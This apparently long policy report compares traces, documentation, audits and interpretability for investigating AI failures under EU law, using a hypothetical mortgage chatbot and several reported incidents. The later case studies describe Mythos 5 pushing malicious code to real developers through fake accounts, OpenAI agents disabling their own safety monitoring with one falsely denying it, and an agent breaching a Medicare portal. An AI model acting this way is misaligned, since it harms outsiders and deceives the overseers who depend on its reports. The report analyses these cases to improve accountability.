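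The BankGPT customer may have no right under Article 86, because the assistant's recommendation was advice and not a lending decision. If a loan officer had instead relied on the assistant's estimate to refuse a mortgage, a useful explanation might read: "The assistant estimated that you could afford £900 a month. It counted your car loan twice. Our officer relied on the estimate and refused your application." The customer could then ask the bank to correct the error. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations under Article 86 must let people effectively challenge decisions. A letter stating only that "an AI system assisted our staff" would clearly fail that test. The bank could write the fuller explanation from its log and the officer's notes.

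Konrad and colleagues make a more general argument against requiring knowledge of a system's internals. Society lets surgeons operate without a theory of how their brains produce each decision, relying instead on training, examinations, monitoring, malpractice claims and the power to withdraw a licence. They use the term "open-box fallacy" for treating an understanding of internals as the decisive condition for deploying AI. They argue that people do not need this understanding when they can check the outputs independently, and that it is not enough if nobody monitors the system, answers for it or can withdraw it.

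The comparison with surgeons is imperfect because a flaw in a widely used model can affect the customers of hundreds of banks in the same week, while a surgeon's bad habit affects only that surgeon's patients. It is therefore more valuable to find flaws before release, including by looking inside the model. But holding a bank responsible after something goes wrong still does not require an explanation of the model's internal workings.

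### Missing records and missing causes

In CK's case, according to the Austrian court, the score that the agency disclosed to her indicated very good credit standing, while the actual profiling had led to her being treated as not creditworthy. Even a full understanding of the scoring method would not settle which result the agency had passed to the phone company. That requires a record of the data used, the score produced and the message sent.

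Even if the developer of the model with the hidden goal had kept complete records of the training runs, approvals and conversations, the model would still have concealed its motive when asked. An investigator could have noticed the strange verses in the log, but would have needed further evidence to connect them with a general tendency to please reward models. The model's internal features supplied some of that evidence.

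An account of the model's internal workings could also help when the bank's records reveal a pattern with more than one possible cause. Suppose BankGPT recommends costlier mortgages to customers with certain surnames, even when their finances are identical. The bank can confirm the difference by testing the model with invented customers, and can use the log to identify the version and the manager who released it. The tests and the log may not show whether the model is inferring ethnicity from the surname or has linked a few particular names with expensive districts. The bank has to stop the practice in either case, and customers can hold it to account before anyone knows the cause. But engineers need to know the cause to judge whether removing those names from the prompt would be enough.

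Even when researchers can explain a reply from a model's internals, they usually depend on good records. To draw an attribution graph for a months-old reply, they need the same weights, the full prompt with its template, and whatever the assistant had retrieved from the catalogue. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for drawing these graphs on popular models with downloadable weights. A bank that ran such a model and had kept the files could try the software, but one that rents its model would have to ask the supplier.

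Even if the graph connected the bad advice to a feature for "recommend the premium product", the bank would not know who was accountable. The feature might have come from the supplier's training or from the bank's old transcripts, and linking it to particular documents would require training-data attribution, which is unreliable. The bank could compare the model before and after fine-tuning if it had both versions. If the feature became influential only after fine-tuning, the bank could then look up who had approved the transcripts.

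## What the law requires, and which approach supplies the evidence

In the EU, the AI Act determines which records a company must keep and which authorities can demand them. Its heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, and it has separate rules for generated content and for general-purpose models such as the one BankGPT is built on. Companies can combine traceability, documentation, auditing and interpretability to comply. Each duty requires evidence, and the kind required varies by article.

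### The timetable since July 2026

Most of the high-risk duties have not started. They were due on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. This amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the privacy think tank FPF, lists most of the new dates.

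| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Marking of output from newly marketed systems; the Commission's power to enforce the duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking of output from systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 |
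| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in products regulated under Annex I, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk duties for older systems intended for public authorities |

A private company's system already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply to it is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) equates such a change with a substantial modification, which the Act defines as an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. If the bank launches BankGPT before 2 December 2027 and wants to rely on this exemption, it will need records of what it has changed since. The exemption may not last long if the assistant's templates and model change every few months.

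### Which duties fall on the bank

Annex III covers systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness. BankGPT probably falls within this category if loan officers rely on its affordability estimates, but it probably wouldn't if it only explained products. Suppose it is covered and the bank launches it after the rules start to apply.

The bank is then both the provider and the deployer of the high-risk system, because it developed the assistant and put it into service under its own name. The company that supplies the base model has a different legal role, as the provider of a general-purpose model. The bank must therefore write the technical file and assess its own assistant, even though it cannot see how that company trained the model.

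Article 25 addresses this problem by requiring the bank and its supplier to agree in writing what information, technical access and help the bank needs to comply, according to the amended text compiled in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Omnibus also makes breaches of this duty punishable by fines. This strengthens the bank's position considerably, since it previously had little except its bargaining power. But the article does not explicitly require the supplier to keep old versions of the model or a log of the bank's requests, so the bank should ask for both in the contract.

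### The technical file and the log

Article 11 requires the provider to draw up technical documentation before launch, showing how the system meets the Act's requirements, and to keep it up to date. Small and medium-sized companies can use a simplified form, and the Omnibus extends this option to firms with fewer than 750 employees that meet certain financial limits.

A regulator can compare the bank's practice with what the file describes, such as the assistant's intended purpose and the tests it was supposed to pass. The file cannot prove that the bank ran those tests on template 7, or that the version described is the one that answered the customer.

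Article 12 comes closest to requiring traceability by name. High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, with a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose". These records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use.

Article 12 lists the minimum contents of the log for remote biometric identification, including the time of each use and the people who verified a match, but has no such list for credit scoring. The bank could record every request, omit the prompt template and retrieved rates, and argue that it had complied. A regulator could reply that the log would be useless for spotting risks. The article also does not require a hash chain or any other protection against tampering.

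The waiver for template 7 might not appear in the log, because a manager's decision is not an automatically generated event. Article 17 separately requires an accountability framework that sets out who is responsible for what, but banks can meet most of that article by following the governance rules in financial services law. An investigator would therefore depend on the bank's ordinary approval records to find out who granted the waiver.

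The retention periods also differ. Under Article 18, the provider must keep the technical file for 10 years after launch. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. If a company kept its logs for only six months, a customer who received advice in January and complained in September might find that the provider still had the technical file but the company no longer had the record of the conversation.

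Keeping logs for only six months would be hard to justify for advice about a 25-year mortgage. Banks also have to keep these logs as part of the records required by financial services law, which may set a longer period. Data-protection law, however, may limit how long they can keep them. The supplier has no duty under Article 19 or 26 to keep logs for BankGPT, because it is neither its provider nor its deployer.

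### Who assesses conformity

Before launch, a high-risk system must go through a conformity assessment, which checks whether it meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 43, this assessment is usually not a third-party audit, although people often describe it as one.

| System | Who carries out the assessment |
|---|---|
| Seven of the eight areas in Annex III, including credit scoring, recruitment and education | The provider |
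| Biometrics, the remaining area | The provider, if it has fully applied the relevant standards or official specifications; otherwise an outside body |
| AI in regulated products | An outside body or the manufacturer, depending on the law for that product |

The European Parliament and Council note in the Omnibus that, within Annex III, outside assessors, called notified bodies, are currently relevant only to biometric systems. For regulated products, the Omnibus clarifies that adding a high-risk AI component does not by itself require the manufacturer to use an outside assessor. Where product law allows manufacturers to do the assessment themselves, they may do so only if they have applied standards or specifications that cover all of the Act's requirements for the AI.

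The bank itself would therefore assess BankGPT, using the technical file, quality procedures and test results it had produced. It would then sign a declaration of conformity and attach the CE mark familiar from toys and electrical goods. The declaration makes the bank legally responsible for compliance and gives a regulator a clear statement to test, but the mark does not mean that an auditor has approved the system.

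For most Annex III systems, the Act relies mainly on self-assessment rather than third-party audits, and authorities can demand the evidence later. The Commission can extend third-party assessment to the other seven areas by amending Article 43. For AI systems built into very large online platforms, the independent audits that the Digital Services Act already requires are among the first things regulators will examine.

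Inspections are a serious threat only if the authorities have enough staff to carry them out. The supplier answers to the Commission's AI Office for its model, while *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, indicates that national authorities supervise the systems of financial institutions. By March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would be their contact point, according to the Chinese news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). The deadline was August 2025. Until the national authorities are working properly, a bank's mistaken or dishonest self-assessment could easily go unnoticed.

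### Marking generated content

Article 50 applies whether or not a system is high-risk. Providers must mark generated text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable way so they can be detected as AI-generated. The methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. The duty does not cover tools that only help with standard editing or do not substantially alter what the user supplied.

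As the provider of BankGPT, the bank has to ensure that the assistant's replies carry a mark. It can use its supplier's watermark, but should check that the watermark survives fine-tuning and the bank's own settings. The bank would get the evidence by running a detector on a sample of replies, though a successful test would show only that the marks work.

If BankGPT was on the market before 2 August 2026, the grace period ended on 2 December. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Signing the Commission's Code of Practice would help show compliance. But the European Parliament and Council state that such codes do not create a presumption of conformity, so a regulator can still find a signatory's marks inadequate.

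### Duties for the base model

Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to produce three kinds of documentation. The first is a technical file, which the AI Office and national authorities can request. The second is a description of the model's capabilities and limitations for companies building on it. The third is the public training-data summary, which the AI Accountability Lab criticised as vague. Providers of open-source models do not have to produce the first two unless their model poses systemic risk.

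The description written for companies like the bank could be the most useful of the three for preventing bad advice, because it should warn the bank about known weaknesses. None of them can show whether the outdated mortgage guide influenced the reply. If the bank thinks its supplier's documentation falls short, it can complain to the AI Office through a channel for companies that build on other firms' models, as 高 reports. The supplier would then have to answer to a forum with more power than a customer has.

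Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. A model falls into this group if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes when its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations). Providers must test these models, including by attacking them, assess and reduce risks, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents without undue delay.

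The provider can run the tests itself, though an outside evaluator's findings would probably be more persuasive. Interpretability may also help here, since the article calls for evaluation methods that reflect the state of the art. The Act requires much less interpretability elsewhere. Under Article 14, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to interpret its output correctly, taking into account the tools available. A provider can meet this duty without explaining the model's internal computation.

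In August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the duties for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, obtain access to models to evaluate them, order changes, restrict market access and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). These powers would let it gather evidence beyond a developer's own account. But the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

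After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's rapporteur for the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post, 高 reports. By late November, the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Questions sent months after an incident are of limited use unless the developer kept detailed logs at the time.

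### Monitoring and incident reports

Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how those systems perform throughout their lifetime. Logs supply much of this data, but someone who understands mortgages also has to judge BankGPT's outputs. Even if monitoring shows that bad advice has become more common, the bank may need further tests to find the cause.

The Commission was originally supposed to set a binding template for monitoring plans. Under the Omnibus, it will instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the Annex III duties begin.

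Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights. A provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

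One customer's unsuitable mortgage would probably not count, but recommending more expensive mortgages to people with certain surnames might, because it could be unlawful discrimination. If it did, the bank would have to report it even before its engineers knew why the model was doing it. The bank would need its log and tests with invented customers to show that a link was reasonably likely.

The article also bars a provider from altering the system during an investigation, before telling the authorities, in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. If the bank overwrites template 7 while looking for the fault, the original behaviour may be impossible to reproduce unless the bank has kept every version and can restore the old one.

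artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date for Article 73, which is formally correct because the Omnibus did not postpone the chapter containing it. In practice, the article has little to apply to yet. The rules that define high-risk systems start later, and the exemption for older systems covers the whole Act, so reports about credit-scoring systems will probably begin in December 2027. The European Commission has published draft guidance and a reporting form. In FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, written after the Omnibus was published, the final guidance had still not appeared, although it was due in August 2025.

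### Turning the articles into automatic checks

The Act's requirements are often too vague for an engineer to test. *Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) identifies seven gaps between Articles 8 to 15 and generative systems. It gives 2 August 2026 as the date for the high-risk duties, which have since been delayed, but the delay does not affect the technical problems.

| Gap | Articles | Difficulty |
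|---|---|---|
| Variable output | 10 | The same question can produce different answers, and retrieval changes the model's input |
| Training-data provenance | 11 and 53 | A company controls its own fine-tuning data and retrieval documents, but not the data behind the base model |
| Continuous conformity | 9 | A new template or document index can change behaviour without clearly triggering a new assessment |
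| Human oversight | 14 | An agent may act before anyone can intervene |
| Robustness | 15 | The Act requires "appropriate levels" but gives no number |
| Emergent risks | 9 | Some abilities become apparent only after training or release |
| Fairness | 10 | Bias may lie in the tone or warnings, where there is no single decision to measure |

Paul and Nandy turn these into 43 pass-or-fail checks. Some run before release, others determine whether a release can go ahead, and the rest run while the system is in use. Each check produces a record linked to the relevant article. For example, one check blocks a release if the document index has changed since the last assessment. Another confirms only that the supplier's training-data summary exists in a machine-readable form, so a very vague summary would pass.

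Where the Act gives no number, the provider has to declare one and record its reasons. For robustness, the required pass rate is

*τ = max(τ_floor, τ_baseline − δ)*

Here *τ_baseline* is the rate claimed in the technical file, *δ* is the largest acceptable drop, and *τ_floor* is a minimum taken from a published benchmark or standard. Suppose the bank claims that BankGPT resists 96 per cent of attacks and allows a drop of 4 percentage points, and the floor is 90 per cent. The assistant must resist 92 per cent of attacks. If the bank had claimed only 92 per cent, the requirement would fall to the floor of 90 per cent. A provider can make the test easier by claiming less, so the protection depends heavily on a sensible floor.

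The checks were tested on two company systems. One was an advisory chatbot that handled 12,000 queries a day and drew on 84,000 documents. A manual audit by legal and engineering experts had confirmed eight problems, and the checks found all eight. In one case, the company had rebuilt the document index three times in six weeks without reassessing the system, and the share of made-up answers on a fixed set of 500 questions rose from 3.2 to 7.1 per cent.

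In another test, 500 queries differed only in what they implied about the customer's background. Three of eight measured features varied significantly with that background, most strongly how cautious the advice was and how firmly the chatbot made its recommendations. The checks also found four problems in the second system, which wrote marketing copy, including a complete lack of machine-readable marks.

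The manual audit of the chatbot took 72 hours. The automated audit took 18, including 14 that people spent reviewing failures. This is promising for routine checks, but two systems are a small sample, and Paul and Nandy don't report the number of false alarms. The automated audit matched the manual one, but both could have missed the same problems.

The company reviewed 50 of the chatbot's replies a day, which the check flagged as far too few to detect a 5 per cent deviation in quality with 95 per cent confidence. The meaning of "deviation" here is unclear. If it means catching at least one bad reply when 5 per cent are bad, 59 replies would be enough (1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.95). Detecting a small change from an existing error rate would take many more. Paul and Nandy do not give the number their check required.

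They also argue that rebuilding an index is not a substantial modification, because the model's weights stay the same. This is too generous to providers. The Act's definition covers any unplanned change to the system that affects compliance, and a rebuilt index that doubles the error rate could well affect it. The check is useful whether or not the rebuild counts as a substantial modification, because the company can use it to decide when to investigate.

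### Product liability

Records serve a different purpose under the revised Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853), where they help injured people prove their claims in court. The directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products placed on the market or put into service after that date.

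BankGPT's customer could not use this law to claim for a purely financial loss. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that is not used only for work, and the loss of data not used for work. The assistant that drafted notes after patients' visits is a better example. Suppose the assistant left an abnormal test result out of the notes, and the patient became seriously ill as a result and sued the company that made the assistant.

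The patient would still have to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link, but would have help at several points:

1. If the patient presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence that it holds. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets.
2. If the company fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. It makes the same presumption if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.
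3. If the product is defective and the injury is typical of that defect, the court presumes that one caused the other.
4. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the patient need only show that a defect or causal link is likely. The court then presumes it.

The company can rebut any of these presumptions, and a reliable log would be one of the best ways to do so. The log might show that the draft included the test result and that a clinician deleted it.

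Disclosure covers only evidence that the company has, so a firm might benefit from keeping no logs. The Directive's recitals partly address this by including products that lack legally required logging among those that courts should presume defective. For high-risk AI, however, Article 12's logging duty starts only in December 2027 or August 2028, so until then a claimant would need to find a logging requirement in another law.

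The Directive gives little weight to interpretability. Under its recitals, a court can find that a claimant faces excessive difficulties even if the claimant does not explain the AI system's specific characteristics or how they make causation harder to prove. A company that cannot explain its own model may therefore find the presumption hard to rebut.

### Marking rules in China and California

China and California also require marks on AI-generated content. China's labelling measures, issued by its internet regulator and three other government bodies, have applied since 1 September 2025. A later law, AB 853, delayed the start of California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, from 1 January 2026 to 2 August 2026.

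| | EU | China | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content that needs a hidden mark | Text, images, audio and video | Files containing generated text, images, audio or video | Images, audio and video |
| Providers covered | All, with exceptions such as standard editing tools | Online services that generate content | Those with more than a million monthly users |
| Visible label | Required mainly for deepfakes and some public-interest text | Required for many kinds of content | Providers must offer users the option |
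| Identifying details in the mark | None specified in Article 50 | Provider's name or code and a content number | Provider, system and version, time and a unique identifier |
| Platforms' duties | None under Article 50 | Check files for marks and label the posts | From 1 January 2027, large platforms must detect standard provenance data and show it to users |

California's rules would give an investigator the most detail about a picture, because the version and time could lead directly to the right entries in a provider's log. They would not help with BankGPT's replies, which are text. The EU's rules cover text, but the watermark may show only that a particular supplier's model was involved.

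China goes furthest in making platforms act on marks. If a platform finds a hidden mark, it must label the post as AI-generated. If it finds no mark but the user declares that the content is AI-generated, it must label the post as possibly AI-generated. If there is neither a mark nor a declaration but the platform detects other signs of AI generation, it must label the post as suspected to be AI-generated.

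China also lets a user ask for content without a visible label if the user accepts responsibility for labelling it, but the provider must then keep a record of the recipient for at least six months. The record makes it easier to trace a misleading picture to a person, and it also shows the authorities who asked for unlabelled content. California, by contrast, generally bars detection tools from revealing personal information found in a file's provenance data.

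## The four approaches applied to the same failures

This section uses four failures, one invented and three real, to compare how well each approach helps answer the investigator's five questions: what happened, which component caused it, who authorised it, whether it breached a standard and what remedy follows.

| Failure | Traces | Documentation | Third-party audit | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
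| BankGPT's mortgage advice | What happened, who authorised it and most of the cause | The standard | Whether the records are complete | A deeper cause, if the bank needs one |
| Grok, May 2025 | What happened and the cause, but only for xAI | Prompts published afterwards | None made public | Not needed |
| Mythos 5, July 2026 | What happened, and what the testers had allowed | The limits of the test, including a mistake | An outside review of the testers' account | Untested; replays and questions suggest a cause |
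| OpenAI's agents, 2026 | What happened, despite an agent's denial | OpenAI's incident reports, written afterwards | An investigation of one incident | Might help with a cause that OpenAI cannot explain |

No cell contains a remedy, because that has to come from a bank, regulator or court.

### Resolving the bank's complaint

Ojewale and colleagues outline how the bank would query its trail, but they don't specify what caused the bad advice. Suppose the conversation took place on 20 March and the customer complained in July.

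The complaint gives the review team a name, a date and the channel, which was the bank's mobile app. The rollout entries show that the app was using version 3 of the fine-tuned model on 20 March. The configuration entries show that prompt template 7 had replaced template 6 on 1 March. The team then opens the stored conversation, in which the customer had mentioned taking home £3,000 a month and paying £300 a month on a car loan. The catalogue had supplied the correct rule for this mortgage, which is that total debt repayments must not exceed 40 per cent of take-home income.

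The mortgage would have cost £1,050 a month. With the car loan, the customer's repayments would have come to £1,350, or 45 per cent of income, so the customer did not qualify. The assistant's reply gives the figure as 35 per cent. The model had the right rule and did the division correctly, but it left out the car loan (1,050 / 3,000).

Comparing the two templates suggests why. Template 6 included an instruction to add up all the customer's monthly debts, which someone had shortened in template 7 to "compare the monthly repayment with income". The team runs the customer's question 200 times with each template, and the assistant recommends the mortgage 170 times with template 7 and 4 times with template 6. Template 7 is therefore the main cause. The 4 failures with template 6 suggest the model occasionally ignores a loan even with proper instructions. Interpretability might help the engineers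 understand those failures, but the bank can withdraw template 7 without it.

The approval entries contain the waiver, in which a manager let template 7 skip its suitability test for 14 days because a new product was about to launch. The waiver expired on 15 March, five days before the conversation, so although the manager had authorised the release, nobody had authorised the bank to keep using the template by 20 March. The advice breached the product's eligibility rule, and the bank also breached the terms of its own waiver. An auditor can check the trail against the hashes lodged with the regulator to confirm that nobody wrote the waiver after the complaint.

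Each record matters for a different reason, which becomes clear if the team loses one and keeps the rest:

- Without the stored conversation, the team cannot establish what happened. It has only the customer's recollection, or a screenshot if the customer took one.
- Without the model version, it cannot run the two templates on the right model, so it cannot confirm the cause.
- Without the text of template 7, it cannot tell a bad instruction from a bad model. This also leaves the cause open.
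- Without the retrieved rule, it cannot tell whether the assistant misapplied the current rule or correctly applied an old one. Again, the cause is uncertain.
- Without the waiver, it cannot say who authorised the untested template, and it might blame the engineer who switched it on.
- Without the written lending policy and the standard for testing templates, it cannot say whether anyone breached them.
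- Without the rollout entries, it can compensate this customer but cannot identify everyone else who used template 7, so it cannot work out the full remedy.

Losing the conversation does the most damage, because nobody else is likely to have the exact reply. The bank might recover the model version from its supplier's bills, or the template from an engineer's laptop. The lending policy is the only item on the list that belongs to documentation, and logging could not replace it.

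### Grok's unauthorised prompt change

On 14 May 2025, Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, began answering unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. The next day, xAI said on X that someone had made an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt at about 3.15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. According to xAI, the change violated company policy, and whoever made it had bypassed the usual review of prompt changes.

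Change records work best on failures like this one. If xAI had a dated copy of each prompt, it could find the cause by comparing two versions, without examining the model's internals or retraining it.

Outsiders could verify much less. Grok's replies were public and timestamped, and their sudden appearance under posts about other subjects fits a changed prompt better than a gradual change in the model. The Guardian reported that Grok had told users its creators had instructed it to treat the genocide as real. This partly matched xAI's account, but a chatbot can invent an explanation. Nobody outside the company could check what the change said, when it was made or who made it, and xAI did not name the person.

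The claim that the change was unauthorised is the hardest to check, because a log with no approval for 14 May would look the same whether an employee acted alone, a manager agreed in conversation, or someone later deleted the entry. A hash of the log lodged with an outside party that morning would rule out a later deletion. Ruling out spoken approval would require interviews, which an auditor with access to staff could carry out.

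xAI chose its own remedy. It promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a website where developers share code, to stop employees changing them without review, and to have staff monitor the bot around the clock. Publishing the prompts helped, but only to a degree. When Grok posted antisemitic messages in July 2025, anyone could see that xAI had recently told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and that the company then removed the line. But xAI attributed the failure to a faulty update in code upstream of the bot, which the published prompts had not revealed. Readers also had no way to confirm that the prompts on GitHub were the ones in use.

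### Mythos 5 and the real software project

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave several models a hacking exercise in which they had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a small simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and turned off the developers' cyber safeguards. It found that in 10 of the 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

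In the worst run, Mythos 5 first tried the permitted methods and failed. It then detected that a machine in the network contacted GitHub, and submitted malicious code to a project there so that the machine would download it. The project's developers had nothing to do with the test. When they hesitated, the model used fake accounts to press them to accept the code. They refused, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that the incident caused no real-world harm.

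The transcripts established what happened because they contained the model's actions, messages and written reasoning. They also helped establish what the testers had done. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the instructions mistakenly prohibited the intended route, which made it very hard to succeed within the rules. This mistake helps explain why the permitted methods failed, but it did not give the model permission to attack strangers.

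The transcripts did not establish whether the model had recognised the developers as real. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that, in early August, AISI was still unsure when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. Mythos 5 had called the people it was targeting "personas", as though the testers had invented them.

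On long tasks, the software periodically replaces an agent's history with a summary, and the agent continues from there. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), AISI's full report on the case, found that the summary also misleadingly described real people and real parts of the internet as simulated. If AISI had kept only the summaries to save space, its investigators would have read the agent's mistake as fact.

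#### What the replays added

Järviniemi and colleagues restarted the run from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They corrected the misleading words in the summary and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. Another program imitated the internet, so nothing reached a real person. With all 16 statements, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays. When they also added a section with the words "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25. They counted preparing an attack as continuing it, so the model may not have delivered harmful code in every replay they counted.

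Anthropic ran its own replays for Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), and at first glance they seem to contradict AISI's. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) gives the main figures:

- Starting from early points in the run, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of replays.
- When Anthropic rewrote part of the model's earlier reasoning so that it mentioned possible harm to real people, this fell to 13 per cent.
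- Starting from the middle of the attack or later, the model stopped by itself in 2 per cent of replays, and in 5 per cent when the edited transcript showed that the developers were real.

A warning about real people therefore made a large difference in one set of replays and almost none in the other. The most likely reason is timing, since AISI added its statements when the model was about to submit the code and had already chosen its target. Anthropic's hypothesis, quoted in *Anthropic reveals Mythos 5 tried submitting malicious code to an open-source project* (Deutscher, 2026), is that the model has a kind of "momentum", because its notes and earlier actions imply that someone has approved its current path. But the type of edit could also explain the difference, since Anthropic's early edit changed the model's own reasoning, while AISI's changed the facts in its notes. Separating the two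 explanations would require making the same edit at both points.

Replays show how often the model behaves in a certain way, but they are weaker evidence about the original event than the transcript is. Both organisations simulated the model's tools, and AISI had rewritten the notes that may have encouraged the attack.

#### What questioning added

Järviniemi and colleagues also stopped the replays and asked the model about its target. After about four of the added statements, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the test's scope. When they let it continue the task instead, it still attacked. An auditor who only interviewed the model would have concluded that it understood the limits and would respect them.

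The models' answers also depended on how the question was worded. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. When the question was whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between answers and actions was clear only for Mythos 5 and two other Claude models.

Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated. The most common, in 90 per cent of its answers, was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human developers use such assistants. In 12 per cent of answers it treated dates in 2026 as a sign of a fake world, although it was 2026 and Anthropic had released the model that June. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid reason, all of which favoured the conclusion that would let the model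 carry on.

They call this "motivated reasoning" and suggest that training may have rewarded conclusions that help a model finish its task. This is plausible, but their evidence is indirect because it consists of what the model did and wrote, and they had no detailed information about its training. Anthropic is better placed to test the idea.

Not knowing the cause also makes it harder to choose a remedy. In a wider test with 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, compared with 0.3 per cent for its successor, Mythos 5.1, and none for Claude Opus 5.5. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed, while AISI cannot rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised a test. If they were,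 replacing the old model might not fix the problem. Interpretability could be especially useful here, because if researchers could find and suppress the features that represent being tested, they could see whether the good behaviour remained.

#### Who checked the testers

AISI was an outside evaluator of Anthropic's model, but it had also written the faulty instructions and allowed internet access. It admitted that its own choices had partly enabled the behaviour. As the model's developer, Anthropic also had an interest in the result. The two organisations agreed terms for analysing the unredacted transcripts, and Järviniemi and colleagues report that AISI is sharing the transcripts with METR for an independent review. METR can at least check whether the published accounts match the evidence.

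The runs began on 25 July, and Bot Mutiny reports that AISI discovered the problem on 28 July, when its security team saw data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. AISI had not detected the problem from the transcripts. It contained the incident within about an hour. It then searched roughly 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

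Anthropic had also overlooked evidence in its own files. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four other cases in which Claude models gained access to real systems during tests. The company found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth dated from January, but the company found it only in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR for an outside review. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged, but found no further cases as serious.

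### OpenAI's agents and the Medicare portal

By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). On 20 October it described two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

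OpenAI would have had no reason to suspect a problem if the agent's false denial had been its only evidence. A company should therefore not let an agent write the only record of its own actions, whether as a summary, as in the Mythos 5 case, or as an answer to a question. The false answer is still worth keeping, because an investigator may want to know whether the agent had lost track of its earlier actions or was concealing them.

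The records did not explain the agents' behaviour. OpenAI said it could be "benign" over-persistence, meaning the agents had tried too hard to finish their tasks, but admitted that it had no satisfying explanation. Replays could show how often the behaviour recurs and which instructions provoke it. Evidence from the model's internals might help distinguish concealment from confusion.

Outsiders occasionally discover such activity without the developer's records. Järviniemi and colleagues' list of incidents involving OpenAI's models includes a September report by the research group Transluce, which found early activity by rogue agents on urlquery.net, a public service for checking web addresses. But a public website shows only the part of an agent's activity that passes through it. Investigators still need the developer's records to learn what instructions the agent had and who was supposed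 to be supervising it.

In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

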